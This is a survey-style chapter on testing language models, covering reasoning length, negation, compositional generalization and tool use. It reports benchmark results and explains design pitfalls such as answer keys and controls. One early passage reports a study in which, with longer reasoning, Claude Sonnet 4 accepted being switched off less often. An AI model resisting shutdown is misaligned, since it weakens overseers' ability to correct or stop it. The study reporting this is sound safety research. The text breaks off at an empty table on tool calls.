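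Another version gives better evidence of what causes the errors. It imitates a famous puzzle about shared birthdays but only asks how many rooms there are, which is 1. Models often wrote that they recognised the puzzle and then tried to apply its complicated solution. Adding irrelevant statements tended to raise accuracy when the researchers set the budget, most clearly for o3. This fits the explanation that the familiar wording caused the errors, because the extra statements made the puzzle harder to recognise.

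In a third task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study correlated most strongly with the actual grades. With longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress, which predicted grades less well. Adding solved examples to the prompt largely corrected this, as it had corrected several failures in PaLM.

A model that makes a mistake early may keep writing because it cannot resolve the resulting contradiction, so a link between long reasoning and wrong answers does not show that the length caused the errors. On logic puzzles, accuracy fell with length more consistently when models chose their own length than when researchers set a budget. The longest answers often contained repeated attempts to resolve contradictions, so difficulty with the puzzle may partly explain their length. Claude Opus 4's decline on the counting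 questions is stronger evidence that length does harm, because it appeared under both methods.

Gema and colleagues also ran 15 sets of questions about safety. In one set, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% with longer reasoning, while o3's share rose slightly. They studied this set more closely because its trends were clear, whereas most of the other sets showed flat or irregular results.

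Later work found declines on ordinary test questions as well. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested a reasoning model, R1-32B, on difficult science questions with different limits on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it could use to reason. Its accuracy rose from 41.4% at 2,000 tokens to 55.6% at 10,000, then fell to 53.1% at 16,000. At the highest limit, changes from a right answer to a wrong one were 2.84 times as common as changes the other way. The drop in minimal pairs depends on the same two counts. The final fall of 2.5 points is small, and the model still did far better than at 2,000 tokens.

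The best limit on reasoning length varies by task. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that, in tests of how well models understand other people's beliefs, one model did best with a limit of 2,000 tokens on one set and 1,000 on another. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes many experiments in which accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and notes that wrong answers often come with longer reasoning. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) also reports that shorter answers are more accurate on average, but such averages don't show whether the extra length causes errors or the model was already struggling.

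*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) addresses this problem more directly. It finds the point in a model's reasoning where the correct answer first emerges, then tracks whether further reasoning changes it. The earlier reasoning serves as the control for the later reasoning, so a change from right to wrong cannot be due to a harder question or to a model that never found the answer.

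## Negation

Adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, so negation is an obvious thing to test with minimal pairs. But it is hard to test well, because its effect depends on how much of the sentence it covers, how it is worded and what the reader should conclude when evidence is missing.

### Scope, form and missing evidence

The scope of a negation is the part of the sentence it applies to. "Ana didn't leave because of the noise" can mean that the noise made her stay, or that she left for some other reason. Anyone writing an answer key for the question "Did Ana leave?" has to assume one reading. In "The man without a hat is holding a dog", the negation applies to the hat, not the dog, so a model that reacts to every negative word will make mistakes.

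*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) lists 214 words and phrases that express negation. Of these, 167 use a prefix or suffix ("unable", "careless"), 36 are other single words ("not", "forbid") and 11 are phrases ("no longer"). A tester cannot find them by spelling alone, because "a" is a negative prefix in "atypical" but not in "attention".

Some negation words add meaning beyond "not". Yoon and colleagues made negated questions with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". "What is never the capital of India?" covers all of history as well as today. GPT-5.6 Luna checked the 126,756 pairs and rejected 17% of them, nearly always because the negation did not simply reverse the original question. "Never" accounted for 84% of those scope failures. People also found scope hard to judge. When three of the researchers checked 240 pairs, all three agreed about scope on only 77%.

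A third difficulty is that "not shown" does not always mean "false". A library that lends books to anyone without a recorded fine treats a missing record as proof that there is no fine, but a doctor cannot assume that an untested patient has no allergy. Both may write "no known fines" or "no known allergies" in their notes, so a question about such notes has no single correct answer until someone states whether a missing record counts as "no".

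### How a model can score 50% while ignoring "not"

Suppose a test pairs each yes-or-no question with its negation, and negating a question always reverses the correct answer. If negation doesn't change a model's answers, the model gets exactly one question in each pair right. It scores 50% on individual questions and 0% on complete pairs, however accurate it is on the original questions.

A model that always answers yes gets the same two scores for a different reason. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) uses a design that can distinguish the two cases. Its questions are about inferences with words such as "might" and "probably", some valid (Ana must be at the party, so she is probably there) and others invalid (Ana might be there, so she is probably there). Each question has a plain and a negated version. The table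 shows how two hypothetical models would score.

| | Valid, plain | Valid, negated | Invalid, plain | Invalid, negated | Average | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | No | No | Yes | | |
| Ignores negation | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always says yes | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, scored close to the last row, with 99.7%, 16%, 3% and 88%. To detect such models, Hasan and colleagues recommend reporting a "competence floor", the lower of a model's accuracy on questions whose answer is yes and its accuracy on questions whose answer is no. A model that always says yes has a floor of zero. Only 9 of the 29 models they tested had a floor above 50%, the level of random guessing.

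The floor does not detect every problem with negation. The imaginary model that ignores negation gets half of the yes questions and half of the no questions right, so its floor is 50%, the same as a coin toss. To find the problem, a tester has to compare the model's accuracy on plain and negated questions, which the researchers also report.

### How four challenge sets test negation

NeQA, CondaQA, NevIR and ScoNe, all published between 2022 and 2024, each handle these problems differently.

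NeQA adds a negation to two-option common-sense questions. One item reads, "If a cat has a body temp that is below average, it isn't in", followed by the options "danger" and "safe ranges". Having only two options makes the answer key easy to reverse, so the correct answer here changes from "danger" to "safe ranges". But NeQA scores only the negated questions and has no controls to show whether a model knew the original answers. A model that preferred implausible answers would also do well.

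For CondaQA, people wrote a question about a Wikipedia passage containing a negation, then edited the passage in three ways to create controls. An invented example is the passage "The ferry does not run in winter" with the question "Can visitors take the ferry in January?"

| Version | Passage | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The ferry does not run in winter. | No |
| Paraphrase | The ferry stops for the winter. | No |
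| Changed scope | The ferry runs in winter, but not at night. | Yes |
| Negation removed | The ferry runs in winter. | Yes |

CondaQA's paraphrased passages show whether new wording alone causes errors. A model gets credit for a group of passages only if all its answers for that group are right, so a model that ignores negation gets none. Tan and Blanco trained BERT-large on CondaQA and found that it answered 46.8% of the questions correctly but got only 2.2% of the groups entirely right. However, people edited the passages freely, so two versions of a passage can differ in more than the negation.

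NevIR tests search programs. Each item has two documents that differ in a negation and two queries, each of which matches one document. For example, one query might be for a ferry that runs in winter and the other for a ferry that closes for the winter. The program gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, which random ranking would do 25% of the time. A program that ignores negation will tend to rank the same document first both times and get no credit. Tan and Blanco turned NevIR into multiple-choice questions for language models and scored each query separately. That makes the set easier to use, but a model that always picks the same document now scores 50%.

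ScoNe tests the scope of negation through whether one sentence follows from another. Its items come in groups of six, with up to two negations, some of which don't affect the answer. "The boy is not holding a poodle" follows from "The boy is not holding a dog", but not from "The boy, who is not tall, is holding a dog", although that sentence also contains "not". A model therefore can't succeed by reacting to the word alone, but the sentences are regular enough for it to learn their pattern. Tan and Blanco report that older models trained on ScoNe's own examples scored above 99% on several parts of the test, so they trained those models on ordinary data before testing them on ScoNe.

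### Why NeQA scores fell and then rose

In the Inverse Scaling Prize, small models did about as well as random guessing on NeQA, and larger ones did worse. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023), by NeQA's creators Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, found that with stronger models or better prompts, this decline became first a U-shaped trend and then a steady improvement with model size.

They explained this by dividing NeQA into two subtasks, answering the original question and understanding the negation. As models grew, the first ability improved steadily, while the second stayed poor up to a certain size and then improved quickly.

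A simple formula shows how these two trends can produce a U. Let q be the chance that a model knows the answer to the original question, and r the chance that it applies the negation. With two options, it gets the negated question right if it does both or neither, so its accuracy is

qr + (1 − q)(1 − r).

Each extra point of q changes the score by 2r − 1 points. When r is below 50%, a model with more knowledge (a higher q) scores lower. The values of q and r below are invented.

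| Model size | Knows the original answer (q) | Applies the negation (r) | Score on negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 55% | 10% | 46% |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 26% |
| Large | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Very large | 95% | 90% | 86% |

The medium model scores lower than the small one because it has learned more of the answers that the negations rule out, not because it is worse at negation. The falling scores were therefore compatible with improving models.

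### Repeating the original answer

Yoon and colleagues counted a negated question only if the model had answered its plain version correctly, a control that NeQA lacks. They also kept all 105,048 pairs that passed the quality check, whether or not any model failed them, so selection does not inflate the failure rates.

The eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. Gemma 3 27B, an older open model, had the lowest rate, compared with 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The comparison is rough because each model's rate covers only questions whose plain version it got right. Still, it gives no evidence that the newer commercial models have overcome the problem. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna did worst on questions about an invented world, repeating their original answer 65% and 68% of the time.

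GPT-5.6 Luna also judged the answers, including its own. To check its verdicts, three of the researchers judged answers by Gemma 3 12B, and their majority verdict on repetition matched GPT-5.6 Luna's in 98% of cases.

A more serious objection is that people rarely ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, so a model that answers "Madrid" might have treated "not" as a typing error, as some people would. Experiments on Gemma 3 12B count against this explanation, at least for that model. Adding the negation changed the model's internal activity even when its answer stayed the same, though less than when the answer changed. Doubling these changes in selected neurons made the model give a different answer in about 41% of the failures. The negation's effect seems to have been too weak to override an answer the model strongly favoured.

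They also tried to fix the problem with training. Ordinary training on examples raised the share of changed answers on five other data sets from 47% to 87%, but the model had learned to rely on a few stock replies, as if it answered "Paris" whenever someone asked what was not a capital. When its most common reply to negated questions was also the answer it had to avoid, it gave that answer 81% of the time, up from 66% before the training. The researchers then designed a training method that requires a stronger correction for more confident answers. This method reached 85% on the five data sets and kept most of the variety in the model's answers. Anyone who trains a model to pass a negation test should therefore check how varied its new answers are.

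### Questions that the evidence leaves open

*Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can follow a stated rule for interpreting "not shown". Suppose the day guard is on duty unless the night guard is shown to be, and vice versa. Either guard could be on duty without contradicting these rules, so whether the day guard is on duty depends on how we read "not shown".

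| Reading | Is the day guard on duty? |
|---|---|
| Yes if it is true in at least one consistent account | Yes |
| Yes only if it is true in every consistent account | No |
| True or false only if the facts settle it | Undefined |
| Try to prove it, and treat failure as "false" | The search goes round in circles |

The researchers generated 120 small sets of rules and used logic programs to compute the answer under each reading. All four readings gave the same answer in a quarter of the sets, which served as controls. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got every item right under all four readings. An older OpenAI model, o4-mini, scored 98% to 100% on three readings but 81% on the one that allows "undefined", mostly because it answered "false" when the correct answer was "undefined".

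The strongest of three older open models, Qwen2.5-coder 32B, scored between 59% and 74%, depending on the reading. It did no better on the controls (65%) than on the other items (62% to 72%), so choosing the wrong reading cannot be its main problem. Llama3-8B and DeepSeek-R1 32B did show that problem, getting about 80% of the controls right but only 30% to 52% of the items in the other groups. All three models often changed their answer when the researchers changed only the order of the rules.

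Some of the correct answers were lucky. Some sets of rules contradict themselves, so no consistent account exists. A statement then counts as true in "every" account, because there is no account in which it is false. Llama3-8B correctly answered yes on 25 of 30 such items. When asked instead whether the statement was true in at least one account, where the correct answer is no, it got only 2 of the same 30 right. It had apparently followed the rules forward without noticing the contradiction, which the first question alone would not have revealed.

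The models could often state the rules even when they could not apply them. On another 44 items, Qwen2.5-coder got 59% right by itself, but 95% when it only had to translate the text into formal rules for a logic program to solve.

The difference between "not shown" and "false" also affects the answer key used by Hasan and colleagues. If Ana might be at the party, it does not follow that she will probably be there, so their key says yes to "Is it false that Ana will probably be there?" But the premise leaves the matter open, so a careful person could answer no both to that question and to "Is it true that Ana will probably be there?" Claude Opus 4.7 got 87% of the plain questions about invalid inferences right, but only 25% of the negated ones. Some of that gap may come from the key. Asking "Is it invalid to conclude that Ana will probably be there?" avoids the problem.

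### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

Hasan and colleagues also compared two ways of writing the same negation. One used a prefix ("Is it incorrect that...?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that...?"), and the other used "not" ("Is it not correct that...?" or "Is it not valid to conclude that...?"). Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". Guessing would give 50%, so on the "not" questions models were systematically choosing the answer that the key marked wrong.

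The researchers point out that the form with "not" is ambiguous. A person who asks "Is it not correct that the shop is open?" often expects agreement, so "yes" means that the shop is open. If models read the question this way, they should score much higher with the opposite answer key. The last column gives their scores with that key, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Prefix | "Not" | "Not", with the opposite key |
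|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | 62.8% |

Scoring the first three models with the opposite answer key removes the drop. They probably understood the question as a request for agreement. Gemma 4 31B seems to have switched between the two readings. This explanation does not cover every form. "Is it not probable that...?" can also invite agreement, but average accuracy on it was 56.5%, in line with the negated forms without "not". The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the results describe quick answers.

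Tan and Blanco found that prefixes and separate words also differ as training material. They trained older and small models to predict whether the next sentence of a text would contain a negation. When the negations were prefixes and suffixes, this training raised the share of CondaQA groups that BERT-large got entirely right from 2.2% to 6.7%. Training on single words raised it to 3.7%, and training on phrases to 4.6%. This does not show that prefixes are easier to understand, because without the extra training the model scored 47.0% on questions with prefixes or suffixes and 46.9% on those with single words. The prefix material also contained far more different words, which may have caused the larger gain.

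### Negated proposals about moral dilemmas

Ignoring "not" can also change the advice a model gives. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) presented 16 models with 14 dilemmas, such as whether a hospital may override a patient's refusal of treatment. The models had to agree or disagree with a proposal that someone either should or should not act. The researchers counted disagreement with "should not" as support for the action.

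By this measure, four small open models supported the action 24% of the time when the proposal said "should" and 77% when it said "should not". So, on average, they disagreed with the proposal almost as often without "not" (76%) as with it (77%).

The measure exaggerates models' support for the actions, because a model that rejects a prohibition may only be declining to take a side. People who coded a sample of the responses found that the simple count overstated real support by 38%. In 13% of the responses, the model's reasons contradicted its decision. Support reached 100% under a more complicated wording, but that wording also added a goal and a condition, so negation alone cannot explain the result.

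Commercial models were mostly steadier, but their sensitivity varied by model and topic. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), the companion audit, measured the gap between the highest and lowest support across four wordings. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was 100 points on financial dilemmas and zero on medical and legal ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, it was zero in medicine, education, business, science, war and law. The four wordings include complicated ones, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of simple negation. Agreement among the models fell from 73% on plain proposals to 59% on simply negated ones.

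### Which weaknesses remain in recent models

The most recent models in these studies are Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every stated reading of "not shown" perfectly, yet often gave the same answer to a question and its negation. GPT-5.6 showed a similar contrast, although each study used a different version. Bao and colleagues told the models exactly how to treat negation, while Yoon and colleagues negated a short question with a single, easily overlooked word. Most likely, these models can reason about negation when a task draws attention to it, but do not reliably respond to it otherwise. Adding an explicit instruction to the short questions would test this.

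Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 still gave very different answers to "incorrect" and "not correct", but much of the difference comes from the ambiguity of the question. The shifts on moral dilemmas appeared in commercial models a generation older, and it is unclear whether their successors show the same shifts.

The evidence for more basic failures comes from small or older models. These failures include answering yes to almost everything, disagreeing equally often with "should" and "should not", and losing track of rules when their order changes. Newer open models may have overcome some of them. Gemma 4 31B scored between 78% and 100% on the four readings in a separate public set by Bao and colleagues, which includes harder search problems. The early NeQA trends and BERT's results on CondaQA also come from models that few people would now use for such work.

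None of these tests measures whether a model obeys a prohibition such as "Do not delete any files". Elkins and Chun make this point about their own dilemmas, in which the model gives an opinion on what somebody else should do. A test of obedience would have to give the model files and a reason to delete them, then check whether it deleted them.

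## Compositionality

Answering a negated question combines two abilities, recalling a fact and reversing the answer. Compositionality is the more general ability to combine known parts in new ways. Lake and Baroni (2017) illustrate it in *Generalization without Systematicity* with the invented verb "dax". Anyone who learns what "dax" means will immediately understand "dax twice" and "sing and dax".

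Researchers test compositionality in three main ways. Some tests give a model new combinations of familiar words or rules. Others ask questions that chain two facts together, such as what year a book's author was born. Tests with pictures check whether a model connects words to the right objects, such as whether it can tell a girl in white facing a man in black from a girl in black facing a man in white. In all three, researchers also test the parts separately as a control.

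### New combinations of words

The SCAN test pairs 20,910 commands in a tiny artificial language with the actions that carry them out. "Jump twice" becomes two jumps, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. Lake and Baroni trained small neural networks from scratch on some of the commands and tested them on the rest, so they knew exactly which combinations a network had seen. The table gives the average of five runs for the best network design on each test.

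| Commands left out of training | Accuracy on those commands |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| All commands that take 24 or more actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

The random 20% resembles an ordinary test set, and it reveals no weakness. Its commands were new, but most of their parts appeared many times in the training commands.

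In the last two tests, the networks learned "turn left" or "jump" only as a standalone command. They saw left turns in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", but never saw a jump next to any other action. Adding eight combinations with "jump" to the training data raised accuracy to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. A network that had learned a general rule for "twice" should not have needed these extra examples. But Lake and Baroni concede that the original test may have been too hard to interpret, because nothing in it showed the networks that "jump" was the same sort of word as "walk". *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization.

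Even the 90.3% for "turn left" does not mean the network learned the rule. In one typical run, it correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses sentences closer to ordinary English. The model must translate each sentence into a formula that states who did what. For example, "hedgehog" appears in a single training sentence, as the subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake"), and the test uses it as the object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Small networks trained from scratch got 96% to 99% of ordinary test sentences right, but only 16% to 35% of the new combinations. Results also varied considerably between runs that differed only in their random starting point.

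Some of those failures may have little to do with meaning. *ReCOGS* (2023) argues that incidental details of the required formulas strongly affect the scores. For example, COGS numbers each person, thing and event by the position of its word in the sentence, so a model that works out who ate what but miscounts the words gives a wrong answer.

Newer models do much better on COGS, though not on SCAN's longest commands. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained two open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on both sets. They compared ordinary training, in which a model imitates correct answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for the quality of its whole answer.

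| Test | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer commands | 12% to 18% | 18% to 23% |
| COGS, new combinations | 81% to 82% | 83% to 84% |

The average COGS score can hide a failure on new sentence structures. In 18 of the benchmark's 21 kinds of items, a familiar word appears in a new role, which *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes as mostly filling in fixed templates. Only three kinds require a new sentence structure, such as clauses nested more deeply than any in training. Each kind has 1,000 items, so a model could fail all three of these kinds and still score 86%.

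### When nobody can inspect the training data

Another possible explanation for the newer models' higher scores on COGS is their pretraining. Llama and Qwen had already trained on huge amounts of text, which surely included sentences with "hedgehog" as the object, so they had seen the combination even though it was absent from the COGS training set. SCAN and COGS are also public, so a model may have seen the test items with their answers.

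Developers rarely publish their full training data, so outsiders usually cannot check whether a combination is new to a model. A failure is still informative, because the model may have failed despite having seen the combination before, but a success could come from either combining the parts or remembering the whole.

One solution is to train a model from scratch, as Lake and Baroni did. In *COGITAO*, Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2026) trained small models to move, rotate and otherwise change objects on a grid. The models did well on combinations of changes from their training data but consistently failed on new combinations of the same changes. They had only about a million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, so the result may not hold for models thousands of times larger. The researchers report similar failures by large commercial models on a version of the task,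 but they could not control what data those models were trained on.

Another solution is to show the model every combination and ask for the rule. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, used strings of four letters with two options each, giving 16 possible strings. Each string produced a grid of 16 cells, and each letter determined the contents of four of them. The model saw all 16 strings with their grids and had to write a program that turned the strings into the grids.

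Xu and colleagues scored the programs from 0 to 100. A program with a separate rule for each letter scores 100, and one that only lists the 16 grids scores 0. Each wrong grid lowers the score by about 7 points.

| Cells that each letter determines | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row | 95.7 | 92.9 | 0 |
| One square block | 57.1 | 43.0 | 0 |
| One column | 27.3 | 30.4 | 0 |
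| Four random cells | 0.7 | 10.0 | 0 |

The low scores have different causes. GPT-4o's programs got nearly every grid wrong. When the cells were random, o3-mini's programs got nearly every grid right, but they did little more than list the answers. A test that checked only the outputs would have given o3-mini a nearly perfect score.

The researchers checked whether the models just had trouble with programming. They described the rules for the random cells in words to four models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, and at least 98% of the programs the models wrote were correct. So the difficulty, at least for these models, was finding the rules. But a model with a low score may still have been able to find them. With only 16 possible inputs, listing all the answers is also a correct solution, and the model may have settled for that.

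Predicting new cases and stating a rule are also different skills. After seeing eight examples of the row version, Qwen-Max predicted the grids for new strings with 100% accuracy, but its programs for the same version averaged 46.7. All the models in the table are from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may write better rules.

### Chains of two facts

A model may correctly answer who wrote a book and when that author was born, yet give the wrong year when asked for the birth year of the book's author. Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap in 2022. Testers measure it by asking about each step separately and then about the combination.

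The size of the gap depends on the denominator. Suppose a model gets both steps right on 80 of 100 items, but gets the combination wrong on 20 of those 80. The gap is 20% of all items, but 25% of the eligible ones, where the model got both steps right. The choice of denominator matters when comparing the model with a weaker one.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Items tested | 100 | 100 |
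| Both steps right | 80 | 20 |
| Both steps right, combination wrong | 20 | 15 |
| Gap as a share of all items | 20% | 15% |
| Gap as a share of eligible items | 25% | 75% |

The weaker model has the smaller gap as a share of all items, but only because it rarely gets both facts right. When it does, it usually fails to combine them. The gap as a share of eligible items, where the model gets both facts right, is therefore the better measure of the ability to combine facts, although the eligible items differ between models.

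Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested 18 kinds of two-step task. Some required facts, such as going from a landmark to its country and then to the capital. Others required arithmetic, or finding a word's opposite and translating it into Spanish. They define the gap as a share of examples, without limiting these to eligible ones, but report it as a share of eligible examples. On that measure, Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters failed 20% to 100% of the combinations, depending on the task.

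They also compared a wider range of models on four of the tasks, with 100 items from each.

| Comparison | Gap for the first model | Gap for the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

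Larger models had smaller gaps, but the benefit of size shrank as the models grew. Llama 3 showed no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. o4-mini, which can write out intermediate steps before it answers, had the smallest gap. Writing down an intermediate answer, such as the author's name, turns one two-step question into two easier ones. Khandelwal and Pavlick caution that o4-mini is proprietary, so it is hard to know exactly why it did better.

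The prompts may account for some of the failures. Each gave ten solved examples, such as a book title followed by a year, without saying what connected them. A model that interpreted the year as the publication date would get the answer wrong even if it could combine the two facts. The researchers also tried prompts with explicit instructions, but the figures above come from prompts without them.

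A correct answer does not prove that the model combined the steps of a problem. The researchers examined Llama 3 with a method that maps the model's internal state at each layer to the words it most resembles. When the model translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, the opposite usually appeared in English in the intermediate layers. When it went from a film to the director's birth year, the researchers found no sign of the director. The model may have stored a direct link between the film and the year, although the method could also have missed a director represented in some other form. The presence of an intermediate answer was only weakly related to accuracy, so counting correct answers does not show whether the model used an intermediate step or a direct link.

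### Accumulated errors

A model can also fail a long task without having trouble combining its parts. If each of ten independent steps succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A tester who saw only those two percentages might wrongly conclude that the model could do the steps but not combine them.

To separate the two problems, a tester can measure the success rate of each step and multiply the rates. If the model completes the whole chain about as often as the product predicts, accumulated errors are enough to explain its failures. If it completes the chain much less often, combining the steps probably makes them harder. For example, the model may lose track of an earlier result or do worse as its context gets longer.

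The product is only a rough guide because steps are rarely independent. If the same difficult items cause errors at every step, the failures are concentrated in a few chains, and more chains succeed than the product predicts. A model that can notice and correct its mistakes will also succeed more often than predicted. The section on tool use covers this problem for long chains of tool calls.

### The model and the program around it

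Many AI products consist of a model and a harness, a program that controls the model's input and lets it run code, use tools or call other copies of itself. Testers of these products have to decide whether to measure the model alone or the whole system.

In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) studied the Recursive Language Model (RLM), a harness that stores a long text outside the model's prompt. The model writes code to search the text and can send pieces of it to fresh copies of itself. Ideally, each copy gets a short, familiar task, even if the whole job is longer than anything in the model's training.

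The table gives average scores on eight tests, most of which involve very long texts.

| Model | Alone | In the harness | In the harness, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.5 | 46.1 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 22.6 | 15.3 | 25.0 |

The harness raised Qwen3.8-27B's average by 15.6 points without changing the model. More than half of that gain came from a single test, which requires searching a collection of about 456 million tokens. The harness raised the score on that test from zero to 64.8. The average gain on the other seven tests was about 9 points. Part of the benefit therefore came from giving the model access to material that would not fit in its prompt, rather than from improving its ability to combine things.

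The weaker model, Qwen3-30B, did worse in the harness until it was trained further. For both models, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 design artificial training tasks that required the same strategies as the eight tests, so the gains in the last column partly reflect training for these kinds of test.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues applied the idea behind SCAN's test of longer commands. They trained Qwen3-30B on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With the harness, its results on the long versions closely followed its results on the short ones. Without the harness, it often did well on the short versions but improved much less on the long ones.

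The researchers also report figures for checking accumulated errors. They selected 87 tasks that RLM-27B, their trained version of Qwen3.8-27B, solved 97.5% of the time in the harness. They joined random sets of four into chains, in which the model had to solve each task to see the next one. The third column below is the single-task success rate raised to the fourth power.

| Model in the harness | Single tasks solved | Predicted for chains of four | Chains of four solved |
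|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.7% | 11% | 19.3% |
| RLM-27B | 97.5% | 90% | 55.2% |

RLM-27B falls far short of the prediction. Accumulated errors could explain this only if its real success rate on single tasks were about 86% rather than 97.5%. The 97.5% is probably a little too high, because the researchers picked tasks the model had solved. But the chains allowed two attempts at each task, which should have raised the success rate and may explain why Qwen3.8-27B beat its prediction. RLM-27B therefore seems to have had trouble with the chains beyond accumulated errors.

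This is probably because the model worked through all four tasks in one growing record. Zhang and colleagues trained it to solve one task and then hand the remaining ones to a fresh copy of the system, and it solved 77.5% of the chains. Suggesting this approach in the prompt, without training the model to use it, lowered its success rate from 55.2% to 47.2%. The same training did not help the original Qwen3.8-27B, which often failed the single tasks too.

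A company choosing a product needs the score for the whole system, because that is what it will use. That score is weak evidence of how well the model combines things by itself, since the harness's code may do much of the combining. A tester can separate the two by running the same items with and without the harness and reporting both results. The tester also needs to report the harness's name and version, as with the model, because a different harness could raise or lower the score.

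### Captions that gave away the answer

Tests with pictures usually show a model an image with two captions and ask which one is correct. The wrong caption changes a detail, for example by swapping the colours of two people's clothes. The test is valid only if the model has to look at the picture. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that several widely used sets did not meet this requirement.

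The wrong captions in the earlier sets came from automatic rules that replaced, swapped or shuffled words, and they were often absurd or ungrammatical, such as "The grass is eating the horse". Hsieh and colleagues tested two programs that read only text, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and another that rates its grammar. They took the caption each program rated higher as its answer. On 9 of 10 tasks from the earlier sets, these programs outperformed 17 versions of CLIP, a type of model that scores how well a text matches an image.

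Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement, SugarCrepe. They had ChatGPT write wrong captions that were fluent and made sense. People then compared these with the pictures and removed any that were accurate. For instance, a caption may still be correct after "child" is changed to "girl".

In the last stage, the researchers calculated how much higher each text-only program rated the correct caption than the wrong one. They removed items until every advantage for a correct caption had a matching advantage for a wrong caption on another item. This left 7,512 items, on which the text-only programs scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

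That 50% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers balanced the set against the same two programs. The captions could still contain clues that neither program detects, as Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge. A text-only model that wasn't used in the balancing would be a better check, just as a held-out model is for a set of collected failures.

They also left out captions with an added "no" or "not". In the earlier sets, only the wrong captions had these added negations, so a model could reject any caption that contained one. A set that tests negation with pictures would need negative words in its correct captions too.

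The repair changed how effective a popular training method appeared to be. The method teaches CLIP to reject automatically altered captions. To compare the two kinds of test fairly, the researchers recreated the older type of wrong caption for the same pictures. The table shows accuracy on captions with two parts swapped.

| | Older type of caption | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP after ordinary training | 68.8% | 70.8% |
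| CLIP after training on swapped captions | 94.5% | 76.2% |
| People | 100% | 99.5% |

The special training seemed to almost solve the problem on the older captions, but on SugarCrepe the gain shrank from about 26 points to 5. The model had probably learned to recognise the odd wording of the altered captions more than the contents of the pictures.

Every version of CLIP did worst when the wrong caption was made by swapping words in the correct one. The best version scored 97% when the wrong caption named a different object, but no version scored above 68% when it swapped two objects. People scored 99% on those swaps. A model can reject a caption about a dog by detecting that the picture has no dog. But "a girl in a pink shirt holding a blue umbrella" and "a girl in a blue shirt holding a pink umbrella" contain the same words, so the model has to match each colour to the right object.

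These results describe CLIP models from 2023 and earlier. Hsieh and colleagues did not test models that generate text about pictures, as today's chatbots do, so the scores don't show how well those models handle swapped captions. A tester can also run the text-only check on a chatbot by giving it both captions without the picture and asking which is more likely to be correct. If the chatbot does clearly better than guessing, some of the answers can still be inferred from the captions alone.

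## Tool use

An assistant that only writes text can explain how to return a water bottle to a shop, but to process the return, an assistant needs a tool. A tool is a program or service that the model runs by writing the tool's name and the values the tool needs, called arguments. Assistants that use tools can fail even when nobody is attacking them. The next section covers attacks.

### Where a tool call can go wrong

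Suppose a clinic's assistant can look up patients, register new ones, and book, move or cancel appointments. The control item is "Please book Ana Silva a check-up on Tuesday at 10", and that time is free. Each row of the table changes one thing in this setup.

| Step | Stressor | What changes | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
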